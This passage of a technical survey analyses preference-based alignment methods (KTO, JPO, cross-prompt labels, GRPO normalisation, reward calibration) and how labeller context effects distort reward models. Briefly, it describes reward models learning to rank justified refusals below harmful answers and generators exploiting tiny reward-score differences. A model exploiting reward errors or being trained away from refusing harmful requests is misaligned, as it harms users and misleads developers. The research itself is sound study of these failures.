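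Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the reference point is biased, but reply that a person's would be too, since people would give too much weight to outputs they had recently judged. Decision by sampling describes this kind of context effect. But the two reference points may still differ, because the estimate depends on which answers share a training batch, while the labeller's standard depended on what the labeller had read before giving the label, perhaps months earlier.

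KTO still works well. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that it matched or exceeded methods trained on pairs for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, but they also conclude that no single loss is best in every setting. Yin and colleagues' experiments support this conclusion. On the dialogue data, KTO scored 4 and 8 points higher than DPO with two Llama models, but 11 points lower with Mistral-7B.

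### Choices between two prompts

Bansal and colleagues let a judge make the comparison. Their method, Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), raises the probability of the preferred prompt and answer together, relative to the rejected prompt and answer:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x_w,y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w,y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(x_l,y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l,y_l)}\right)\right]$$

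A language model assigns a probability to any text, including the prompt, so $\pi(x,y)$ is the probability of the prompt $x$ times the probability of the answer $y$ given that prompt. If both answers belong to the same prompt, the prompt's probability cancels and the loss is the same as DPO's. If they belong to different prompts, the loss has an extra term, $\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$, for each prompt.

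The extra term can do the work of the $\beta\log Z(x)$ that Yin and colleagues drop. To see why, look for the joint distribution over prompts and answers that maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the reference distribution. It is $\pi^*(x,y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z$, with a single constant $Z$ for all prompts. Summing over the answers to one prompt gives

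$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log Z$$

The constant $Z$ cancels in every comparison. A model trained this way can therefore store each prompt's level in the probability of the prompt itself, while the probabilities of answers given the prompt stay identical to those in DPO's target solution. Since users supply the prompts, the changed prompt probabilities do no direct harm.

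When a training objective compares answers to different prompts, the model can lower the loss by making the text of the preferred answer's prompt more probable, without learning anything about the answers. The risk is greatest for summaries, because a Reddit post is much longer than its summary and gives the model more text whose probability it can raise.

The cross-prompt labels used in training came from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), not from people. The researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed. They trained Mistral-7B on these labels and ordinary same-prompt labels. On 500 unseen prompts per task, JPO's win rate against the reference answers was 5.2 points higher than DPO's for summaries and 3.3 points higher for dialogue. On AlpacaEval 2, the advantage was 1.8 points.

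JPO had about twice as many labels as DPO in the main comparison, but that does not seem to explain the gain. When JPO used the same number of labels as DPO, half same-prompt and half cross-prompt, its win rate on summaries was 71.9%, still 4.2 points higher than DPO's. With cross-prompt labels alone, the win rate rose from 42.4% with 100 labels to 71.7% with 9,000, and nearly all of the increase came before 4,000.

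A more serious doubt arises because ChatGPT both supplied the training labels and judged the final test. The gains show that a model trained on ChatGPT's cross-prompt choices writes answers that ChatGPT chooses more often. A bias toward longer answers, for instance, would affect both the labels and the test results. Because no person made these choices, the experiment also can't show how context effects in human labels would affect training.

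JPO is practical because it needs no new answers. From 10,000 answers to different prompts, a developer can form about 50 million pairs. One answer per prompt is enough, which Bansal and colleagues consider useful for languages in which answers are hard to collect. They warn that some pairs may not be comparable, such as an answer about cooking fried rice and one about stealing a neighbour's wifi. Annotators might favour the fried rice answer simply because the request was harmless. Bansal and colleagues suggest selecting pairs by how similar their prompts are. Yin and colleagues also use prompt similarity, but to weight pairs.

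### The argument from larger gaps

Sun and colleagues asked why anyone should avoid cross-prompt comparisons, since the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require both answers to share a prompt. They also argue that cross-prompt labels should be more accurate than same-prompt labels.

The argument assumes that a labeller picks the better answer with probability $q(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the quality gap between the two answers and $q$ rises from 0.5 towards 1 as $\Delta$ grows. The theorem also assumes that $q$ rises more and more slowly, and that the qualities of answers to each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with one peak. These distributions have the same shape for every prompt but can differ in centre and spread. Under these conditions, randomly chosen cross-prompt pairs get correct labels at least as often, on average, as randomly chosen same-prompt pairs.

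The proof has two main steps. First, if the answers to two prompts differ in average quality, the gap between them is no longer centred on zero, which makes large gaps more common. Second, if their quality differs in spread, a mixed pair is typically at least as far apart as the average of the two kinds of same-prompt pair. Because $q$ flattens out, a mixture of very easy and very hard pairs also produces more errors than pairs of middling difficulty. The proof assumes that the difference between two answers' qualities has a distribution of the same shape as the qualities themselves. This holds for the normal distribution but not for every distribution listed in the theorem.

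With normal distributions, the effect is easy to calculate. Let $v$ be the variance of quality among answers to one prompt and $u$ the variance of the average quality between prompts. The gap then has a variance of $2v$ within a prompt and $2v + 2u$ across prompts. If $q(\Delta) = \sigma(b\Delta)$, where $b$ is the labeller's sensitivity, accuracy depends only on the product of $b^2$ and the variance of the gap:

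| $b^2$ × variance of the gap | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% |
| 4 | 77.8% |
| 10 | 84.3% |

The paper lists these percentages by the variance of single answers, but its density for the gap between two answers has twice that variance. The percentages match the density only if the listed values are already variances of the gap. If prompts differ as much as answers to one prompt do, comparing answers across prompts doubles the variance of the gap. A labeller who gets 72.5% of same-prompt labels right would then get 77.8% of cross-prompt labels right.

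### Experiments with a simulated labeller

Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt comparisons on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, with answers from six language models (two sizes of Gemma and one of Llama 3, each with and without further training on demonstrations). For each condition they collected 40,000 labels and trained small reward models on embeddings of the prompts and answers. They then generated 500 answers to each test prompt, used the reward model to select one, and measured that answer's quality. Reward models trained on cross-prompt labels selected better answers than those trained on same-prompt labels.

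To find the source of the gain, the researchers varied how much the two answers to each prompt differed in quality. They sampled ten answers per prompt and formed same-prompt pairs from either the two middle-ranked answers or the best and the worst. Same-prompt labels on the middle-ranked answers often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt labels helped greatly. The advantage shrank when the pairs contained the best and worst answers, though cross-prompt labels did no evident harm. Two randomly chosen answers to one prompt were about as close in quality as the two middle ones, so the researchers expect the gain to matter in practice.

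In all of these experiments, the researchers used an existing reward model as the labeller, treated its scores as the truth, and added random errors with exactly the formula $\sigma(b\Delta)$. The simulation therefore assumed that accuracy depends only on the gap, and the experiments cannot test this assumption. They show that cross-prompt labels are useful if it holds.

The same reward model also measured the quality of the chosen answers, so the experiment treated its scores as correct by definition. If it learned from choices between answers to the same prompt, no labels were used to check how its scores compared across prompts. The test only required choosing among answers to the same prompt, so it gives little evidence about whether the trained models scored answers to different prompts correctly on one scale.

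### Whether accuracy depends only on the gap

A person may find it harder to compare a recipe with a medical answer than to compare two recipes. If so, sensitivity falls when the prompts differ, and accuracy may fall with it. In the example where mixing prompts doubles the variance of the gap, halving the sensitivity divides the product by four, from 4 to 1, and accuracy drops to 67.5%. That is worse than the 72.5% for same-prompt labels. The two kinds of label are equally accurate when

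$$\frac{b_{\text{cross}}}{b_{\text{same}}} = \sqrt{\frac{v}{v+u}}$$

With $u = v$, the ratio is 0.71, so a sensitivity loss of about 29% cancels the whole benefit. The tolerable loss is smaller if prompts differ less in average quality:

| Share of quality variation that lies between prompts | Break-even loss of sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 26% | 14% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 75% | 50% |

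Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the share at 26% for the HelpSteer ratings, which would allow a loss of 14%, and at about zero for HelpSteer2, which would allow no loss. Random error in the ratings makes these estimates somewhat too low, and differences between the raters' standards could make them too high or too low.

How often human labellers agree gives some indication of which side of the break-even point they are on. In this model, a higher product of squared sensitivity and gap variance makes each labeller more accurate and makes two labellers agree more often. If people were as sensitive across prompts as within them, they should have agreed at least as often on cross-prompt pairs. In the comparisons that Bansal and colleagues collected, they agreed less often. The difference was clear for summaries but may have been due to chance for chatbot answers. For summaries, then, the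 loss of sensitivity seems to have outweighed any widening of the gaps, though this rests on a single study.

Context effects also break the assumption, because they make a labeller's accuracy depend on the source of the quality gap between two answers. In the earlier model, the labeller's impression of an answer is its quality minus $\lambda$ times the average quality of its kind. When both answers are of the same kind, the subtracted terms cancel and context does not affect accuracy. When they are of different kinds, the labeller sees in full how far each answer is above or below its kind's average, but sees only a share $1-\lambda$ of the difference between the two averages.

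Suppose the two sources of variation are equally large, each kind of prompt has a single level, and the labeller's sensitivity is the same for all pairs. Accuracy is then as follows:

| Strength of the context effect, $\lambda$ | Same-prompt labels correct | Cross-prompt labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| 0.25 | 72.5% | about 76% |
| 0.5 | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| 1 | 72.5% | about 65% |

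A context effect of one half removes the advantage even if comparing unlike answers is no harder. The shifts in the loudness experiments corresponded to values between about 0.2 and 1, so psychologists have found effects this large, at least for sounds. Unlike the errors of an insensitive labeller, these errors all go in the same direction if the labellers have read similar material. Collecting more labels for each pair will then not correct the result, and high agreement between labellers would not reveal the problem.

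Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how useful a label is. When the score gap between two answers is very large, the label is nearly always right but was also easy to predict. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a label is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first answer wins. For a score gap of 4, the better answer wins 98% of the time, and the label carries only about a fourteenth of the information it would carry for two equal answers in the same positions in the embedding space. Sun and colleagues conclude from their own error bounds that comparisons should involve pairs fairly close in reward, which is hard to reconcile with an argument for larger gaps.

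### Later work and current use

The version of the paper that appeared at a machine learning conference, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, keeps the cross-prompt experiments but leaves the theorem out of its main text. The same three researchers offer a better theoretical case in Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), *Reviving The Classics*, a study of how to choose the pairs that labellers see. There, the information from a set of comparisons is

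$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i (\Phi_{i,1} - \Phi_{i,2})(\Phi_{i,1} - \Phi_{i,2})^{\top}\, p_i(1-p_i)$$

where $\Phi_{i,1}$ and $\Phi_{i,2}$ are lists of numbers that represent the two prompt-answer pairs in comparison $i$. A useful comparison involves two answers that differ in many respects but are close enough in quality for the result to be uncertain. The researchers point out that a chess game between a world champion and a beginner teaches us little about either player. Cross-prompt pairs help mainly because they offer more variety. With 500 prompts and ten answers to each, there are 22,500 same-prompt pairs and about 12.5 million cross-prompt ones.

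In most of the experiments, a reward model needed fewer labels to reach a given quality when cross-prompt pairs were allowed. All eight selection methods benefited, and the largest improvement came from one that picks the pairs whose outcome the current reward model is least able to predict. Reward models again stood in for people, which matters more here than in the earlier study. When the model scores a pair as nearly equal, a small shift in a person's impression would often reverse the choice. A developer who used this method with human labellers would therefore select many of the cross-prompt pairs most exposed to context effects.

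In an appendix, Shen and colleagues argue that cross-prompt labelling is possible in practice if a single numerical reward exists and human comparisons follow it. As an easy case, they give two prompts that differ by one word and mean the same thing. They concede that the reward might change so abruptly from one prompt to another that what a model learns on one does not transfer to the other.

Further training methods now use single good-or-bad labels. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual. Direct choices between answers to different prompts are still mostly a research proposal. Lambert writes that AI judges, much like human labellers, usually see one prompt with two answers. The more recent attempts to learn prompt levels, by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski and by Peng and colleagues, used ratings and signs of user satisfaction instead of cross-prompt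 choices.

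## What distorted labels do to the trained model

If labellers rate recipes too generously, the trained model may be unharmed, or it may start answering requests it should refuse. The outcome depends on whether the error is the same for every answer to a prompt, changes the gaps between those answers, or correlates with some feature of them. The worked examples here are derived from the Bradley-Terry formula and the formula for the optimal policy, using invented numbers. Experiments have tested only parts of them.

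### The same error for every answer to a prompt

Suppose context adds an amount $c(x)$ to a labeller's impression of every answer to prompt $x$. Choices between answer $a$ to prompt $x_a$ and answer $b$ to prompt $x_b$ then follow

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big([r(x_a,a) + c(x_a)] - [r(x_b,b) + c(x_b)]\big)$$

With enough labels, a flexible reward model learns $r + c$, up to a constant shared by all prompts. The error depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't change the ranking of answers to a given prompt or the optimal policy.

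Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran an experiment close to this case. They trained one version of a reward model with each prompt's true average rating and another with the averages shuffled between prompts. This left the rating gaps between answers to the same prompt intact. With HelpSteer2 as training data, shuffling lowered the average rating of the chosen answers by 0.021 points when the model picked the best of four answers to one prompt, a drop that could be chance. It lowered the average by 0.078 points when the model selected the top 30% of a pool of answers to different prompts. In a second experiment, with HelpSteer as training data, that drop was 0.111 points, about the same as from leaving the averages out of training altogether.

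Shuffling probably understates the danger of distorted labels, because shuffled errors are unrelated to the content of the prompt and a reward model can't apply them to new prompts. If labellers marked down medical answers in general, the model could learn that pattern and mark down every new medical answer.

### Gaps in unequal units

Policy training normally uses the same $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, for all prompts. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between two answers by $\exp(\text{gap}/\beta)$, where the gap is the difference in their rewards, so doubling the gaps on one prompt has the same effect as halving $\beta$ there.

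If the reference policy gives two answers equally often, their true rewards differ by 1, and $\beta = 1$, training should raise the better answer's share from 50% to 73%. If the reward model has instead learned a difference of 2, the share rises to 88%, and the policy drifts about three times as far from the reference. The net benefit in the table is the gain in true reward minus the drift penalty.

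| Gap the reward model has learned | Share of the better answer | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.09 |
| 1 (correct) | 73% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 98% | −0.12 |

Halving the gap loses about a quarter of the benefit, and doubling it loses more than half. With a gap of 4, leaving the policy unchanged on that prompt would have scored better on the training objective.

Labels can distort training even when labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, because the percentage who choose the better response depends on both how much better it is and how easy the difference is to see. Most labellers will notice that a pancake recipe has no eggs, but many will miss that a medical answer lacks a warning. Suppose both flaws are equally serious, with a true gap of 1, but 88% of labellers pick the better recipe and only 62% pick the better medical answer. The reward model learns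 gaps of about 2 and 0.5. Training then gives too much weight to the recipe flaw and too little to the medical one. DPO has the same problem because it fits the same percentages.

### When the error attaches to a feature of the answers

An offset is harmless to the policy only if the reward model attributes it to the prompt. If the offset correlates with a feature of the answers, the model may attribute it to that feature instead. Because the feature varies between answers to the same prompt, the offset can then change how the model scores those answers relative to each other.

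Refusals are the obvious example, since labellers may favour an answer simply because its request was harmless. Suppose that labellers compare helpful answers to harmless prompts with refusals of harmful ones, and prefer the helpful answer 80% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model can see only whether an answer is a refusal, and gives refusals a weight $\theta$. The best fit is

$$\sigma(\theta) = 0.2, \qquad \theta = \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = -1.39$$

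If we add an equal number of same-prompt labels on the harmful prompts, in which labellers prefer refusing to complying 80% of the time, refusals win half of all comparisons. $\theta$ is then 0 and no longer reflects the preference for refusing in the same-prompt labels. The last column below shows how often a policy that initially refuses half of the harmful requests would refuse them after training with $\beta = 1$.

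| Share of cross-prompt labels | Weight on refusing | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.39 | 80% |
| 10% | 1.05 | 74% |
| 25% | 0.62 | 65% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 100% | −1.39 | 20% |

The labellers may not have made a mistake. Under some guidelines, a refusal is only a partly adequate response to its prompt, so 80% might be the right figure. The damage comes from treating a property of the prompt as a fault in the refusal.

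A reward model that also reads the prompt can avoid this with a second weight, $h$, for harmful prompts. The same-prompt labels require $\theta = 1.39$ and the cross-prompt labels require $\theta + h = -1.39$, so $h$ is −2.77. The model gives every response to a harmful prompt a low score but still scores the refusal above the harmful answer.

It needs the same-prompt labels, though. Without them, any two weights that add up to −1.39 fit equally well, and gradient descent from zero would split the total evenly, giving refusals a weight of −0.69. It also needs enough training, because the two kinds of label initially pull $\theta$ equally in opposite directions, and $\theta$ begins to rise only after $h$ has fallen. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe a single pass through the data as standard practice for reward models, although they found that a second pass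 sometimes helps. It is uncertain how much of this two-weight arithmetic applies to a network with billions of weights.

The best evidence that leakage occurs in practice comes from Peng and colleagues. When they did not correct labels based on users' unfair complaints, their reward model ranked justified refusals below harmful answers. The model read the whole conversation but was trained on labels for single answers, so its training data had no pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. The test did use such pairs, which means that errors in the level of some labels had reversed the order of answers within a prompt. The balance of the other labels also mattered. When the researchers instead left out about 12,000 positive labels recovered from neutral-looking messages, accuracy on refusals fell by 22 points.

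Published reward models probably avoid leakage only partly. In the one Mao and colleagues tested, much of the preference seemed to come from the answers alone, and a leaked offset would end up in that part.

### Uses that depend on the level of the scores

Even a pure offset does harm when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by using a single threshold to block unacceptable answers whatever the question, a use Peng and colleagues mention. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold for each of six reward models so that it kept 30% of the answers to half of their HelpSteer prompts. On the other half, the thresholds kept 26% to 35%. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models, well above the intended 30%. Some of that rise may reflect better answers, because the answers in the two datasets came from different sources.

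Preference scores are also used to filter training data. Suppose recipes and medical answers are equally good, with normally distributed quality, and an offset raises every recipe's score by one standard deviation. Keeping the top 30% of an evenly mixed pool would then keep 46% of the recipes and 14% of the medical answers, so recipes would make up 77% of the new training data. The offset lowers the selection's average quality only from 1.16 to 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so a check on quality might not reveal the problem.

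Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how far the six reward models on HelpSteer fell short of a perfect selection, meaning selection by the human ratings themselves. Taking too many answers from some prompts and too few from others accounted for 0.36 to 0.48 rating points of the shortfall, while misordering the answers to a prompt accounted for 0.035 to 0.055. Part of the first gap can't be closed, because each answer had a single rater, so selecting by the ratings also rewards lucky ratings and lenient raters. It is also unclear whether better selection produces a better language model. In a preliminary comparison, the researchers fine-tuned models on data selected with and without the prompt levels and detected no difference.

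Standard benchmarks would not reveal the problem. In RewardBench 2, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer from four answers to the same prompt. Even the section on questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, compares scores only within a question.

Average scores allow a fair comparison of two language models when both answer the same prompts, because each prompt's offset cancels. The averages are unreliable on live traffic, where the mix of prompts can differ between models. If recipes make up 70% of one model's requests and 30% of another's, and answers to recipe requests are scored one point too high, the first model leads by 0.4 points with no difference in quality.

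Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score above some baseline and lowers the probability of the rest. With one baseline for all prompts, it raises the probability of even the worst answer to a prompt with a high offset. These errors cancel over many samples, so the update is right on average but noisier. If scores varied between prompts as much as the six models' scores do on HelpSteer2, their variance around a shared baseline would be 1.5 to 2.8 times their variance around each prompt's own average.

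*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) warns that a high reward doesn't reliably indicate a good answer unless the prompt and task are taken into account, and describes generating a reference answer to each prompt for comparison. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, computed a baseline for each prompt from several sampled answers.

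### What GRPO removes

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) builds such a baseline into the algorithm. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to PPO, which trains a second network to estimate the baseline. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt and scores them. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the *advantage* of answer $i$, which determines how strongly training pushes its probability up or down, is

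$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Subtracting the mean score for each prompt removes any offset specific to that prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in scale. So if labelling has turned hidden quality $s$ into a score $c(x) + b(x)\,s$, with $b(x)$ positive, the advantages are the same as if the reward model had output $s$.

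Dividing by each group's standard deviation, however, removes real differences in spread along with distortions of the unit. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 in both. The same happens in range-frequency theory, where a judge who goes by the range stretches every set to fill the scale, so the range values are 0, 0.5 and 1 in both groups. A developer could collect labels with perfectly comparable gaps and then lose that information in the division.

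*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per prompt, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so the better answer gets 1 and the worse one gets −1, whatever the gap. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that GRPO learns from pairwise preferences when groups have two answers, and that in general it doesn't combine rewards with the reference policy the way standard RLHF does. The exponential formula behind the calculations on unequal units therefore doesn't apply to GRPO.

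Some developers go further and use ranks. *HumorGen* (2026), a project on writing jokes, tested advantages of

$$A_i = 1 - 2\,\frac{i-1}{G-1}$$

where $i = 1$ is the best answer. This is the frequency value of range-frequency theory, stretched to run from −1 to 1. The researchers had at first avoided ranks because ranks destroy information about how strongly one joke is preferred to another.

None of these steps removes leakage. If the reward model has learned to penalize refusals, it scores them lower than other answers to the same harmful prompt, and the subtraction preserves that difference. Division can make the problem worse, because in a group of two otherwise equal answers, a leaked weight of −0.1 pushes the policy away from refusing as hard as a weight of −1.39 does.

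### The dispute over dividing by the spread

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises dividing by the standard deviation of a question's rewards because this gives some questions more weight than others. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards for a question that the model solves with probability $p$ have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is smallest for very easy and very hard questions, so the division gives them the most weight. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO, still subtracts the mean reward but drops the division.

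*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, the division changes the training objective from the average success rate $p$ to the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The weight on a small improvement is then $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Raising a success rate from 5% to 6% therefore counts for more than twice as much as raising one from 50% to 51%. A developer might want this extra weight on hard questions, but probably not on questions the model already gets right 95% of the time.

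For scores from a reward model, noise is the bigger worry. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as true value plus noise, so that the variance within a group is

$$\sigma_r^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

where $f$ is the true value and $\tau^2$ the variance of the noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true values of the answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 2, about 94% of the variance in their scores is real. If the answers to another prompt differ by only 0.1, the figure is 4%. After division both prompts push the policy equally hard, although the second push is almost entirely noise.

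Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 chatbot prompts with and without the division. Dropping it raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative writing prompts. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports that, in one diagnostic run, the model improved faster and peaked higher without the division. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation. Reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores, the division magnifies the tiny differences, and the generator learns to exploit them.

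Dividing rewards by their spread can even change which answer is best for a single prompt. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) examines models that learn to predict the probability of a random event. Suppose the event happens 70% of the time and the predictions in a group are close together. Higher predictions get more reward when the event happens, and lower ones get more when it doesn't. Under a proper scoring rule, the resulting upward and downward pushes on the predictions balance at 70%. Dividing by the spread after each outcome makes the pushes equally strong, so the more frequent upward push outweighs the downward one and the predictions drift towards 100%. A model that learned to predict whether users would like an answer could become overconfident in the same way.

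The evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues found that the division made little difference in mathematics, where a program checks the answers and the reward has no noise. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters solved 52.6% of school arithmetic problems after standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without the division. Those two runs differ by 1.5 points, nearly as much as the larger gain of 1.8 points, and the training lasted only 80 steps.

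Whether to divide preference scores by their spread on each prompt depends on why the spread differs between prompts. Dividing corrects a distortion if labellers used a wider scale for recipes than for medical answers for the same differences in quality, but it introduces one if the recipes really did differ more in quality or the medical scores differ mostly by chance. It isn't possible to tell which is true from the scores alone.

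Subtracting the mean also has a flaw when groups are small. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. The model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, so only mixed groups count. If a model writes two answers per problem, a mixed group always has an average score of 0.5, and the correct answer gets an advantage of 0.5 before any division. On a problem the model solves 10% of the time, that advantage should be 0.9, measured against the model's true average. On a problem it solves 90% of the time, the advantage should be 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but doesn't remove it.

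### Calibrating rewards across prompts

Instead of adjusting scores within each training group, a developer can first convert them to a common scale. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, replace each score with the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that it beats, counting ties as half:

$$C(x,y) = P_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(r(x,y) = r(x,z)\big)$$

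The calibrated score is again a rank, with the model's own usual answers as the context set. If no answers tie, the scores of those answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. Training on these scores maximises how often the new policy beats the old one, minus the drift penalty. In the experiments, this matched or beat existing methods on that measure, and the trained model exploited errors in the reward model less.

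Calibration of this kind also makes $Z(x)$ identical for all prompts:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

With calibrated rewards, Yin and colleagues' cross-prompt loss could therefore leave out the term in $Z(x)$ without error.

The scores are then comparable across prompts only as measures of how an answer ranks among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. A median answer gets 0.5 on every prompt, whether the reference policy answers that prompt well or badly. That suits policy training, which can only improve on what the model would otherwise have written. It would make the scores unsuitable for filtering training data, because they would no longer show which prompts had good answers.

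Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried to keep that information while correcting its weight. They predicted human ratings from the difference between an answer's score and the average score of reference answers to the same prompt, and from that average. If the reward model had given these averages too much or too little weight, the fitted formula should have selected better answers than the raw scores did. On prompts held out from the fitting, the average rating of the selected answers changed by between −0.011 and 0.018 points. The averages in these models evidently contain errors that one correction factor for all prompts can't repair.

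Training on ratings did more. At 1.7 billion parameters, the version that learned the true prompt averages from HelpSteer2 selected answers rated 0.180 points higher than a version trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. But the same mechanism passes on any distortion. For a prompt $x$, the squared error between scores and ratings includes the term

$$\big(\bar r(x) - \bar h(x)\big)^2$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of its answers and $\bar h(x)$ their average rating. Training pulls the first towards the second whether or not the raters were fair to the prompt. If they marked medical answers a point too low, the reward model would learn to do the same.

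## Designs that put different prompts on one scale

A developer who needs scores that are comparable across prompts has to collect human judgments in a way that makes them comparable. Researchers who measure picture and sound quality, how strong things taste, or public opinion have long faced the same problem, and some of their designs would also work for model answers.

### Linking comparisons

Engineers who test video compression usually ask viewers to compare two compressed versions of the same scene. From these choices, they can rank the versions of a hurdles race and, separately, the versions of a street market, but they can't tell whether a given version of the race looks better than a given version of the market. In a *linking comparison*, viewers compare a version of the race with a version of the market, which lets the engineers put both sets on one scale.

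*From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale* (Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues, 2019) represents comparisons as a graph in which each item is a point and each comparison is a line between two points. All the items can share one scale only if the graph is connected, meaning that a path of comparisons links every item to every other. When people compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt's answers form a separate piece of the graph, so the prompt offset stays unknown.

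In *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of adding cross-scene comparisons to same-scene ones. They compressed five scenes in twelve ways each, making 60 videos. Fifteen viewers compared videos of the same scene, and another fifteen rated each video from 0 to 100 beside its uncompressed original. A third group of fifteen compared different scenes at the same level of compression. As a control, a fourth group made a similar number of extra same-scene comparisons, to separate the effect of cross-scene comparisons from the effect of having more data.

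With same-scene comparisons only, the scores from the choices correlated at 0.925 with the average ratings. Adding the links between scenes raised the correlation to 0.979. The links also made the unit of the choice scale, the gap at which 75% of viewers prefer the better video, more consistent across scenes. Before linking, one unit equaled 5.6 rating points for one scene and 9.4 for another. Afterwards, the five scenes ranged from 6.5 to 8.4. This is probably because the links joined the scenes at four levels of compression. A link at one level only sets the offset between two scales, whereas links near the top and the bottom also constrain their lengths.

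The viewers had an easier task than a labeller comparing a recipe with a medical answer. They had seen examples of compression faults in a training session, and they were asked which video had better quality "in terms of compression artifacts", a much narrower question than which answer is better. The closest equivalent for text might be to ask which of two answers contains more factual errors, but comparisons of that kind would align only the scores for accuracy.

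The analysis also fixed the uncompressed original of every scene at zero, so the scenes shared a reference point before anyone compared them. Prompts have no such point unless the developer assumes that the best possible answers to all of them are equally good. Agreement with the ratings also does not prove that the levels are right. If viewers forgave faults more readily in the race than in the market, the choices and the ratings could share that error.

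Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues expected people's choices to be noisier when they compared images of different scenes, because those comparisons should be harder than comparisons within a scene. They had ten people compare images from ten small groups, with six same-scene and four cross-scene pairs in each, and estimated the noise separately for the two kinds of pair. They found no evidence of a difference in noise, although cross-scene pairs took 3.9 seconds on average and same-scene pairs took 3.3. The test was small, and its result may not apply to text, because Bansal and colleagues found lower agreement on summaries of different posts.

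TID2013 is a much larger image set, with 3,000 distorted images made from 25 photographs. Its creators collected more than 400,000 comparisons, all between versions of the same photograph. Each image's score was the number of comparisons it won out of nine, so the average score was necessarily the same for every photograph. *Psychometric scaling of TID2013 dataset* (Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2018) added four rounds of 3,000 comparisons, mostly between different photographs or with the undistorted originals, and recomputed the scores.

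Mikhailiuk and colleagues then tested both sets of scores on 300 new pairs, chosen because the old and new scores gave the most different predictions for them. The rank correlation between score differences and people's choices was 0.52 for the old scores and 0.69 for the new ones. But all the versions of some photographs still had high new scores, and all the versions of others had low ones. The researchers suggest that there may have been too few links, or that the distortions may really be more annoying in some photographs, for example on faces. A developer who found that all medical answers scored low after linking would face the same uncertainty.

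### How many links 5,000 prompts need

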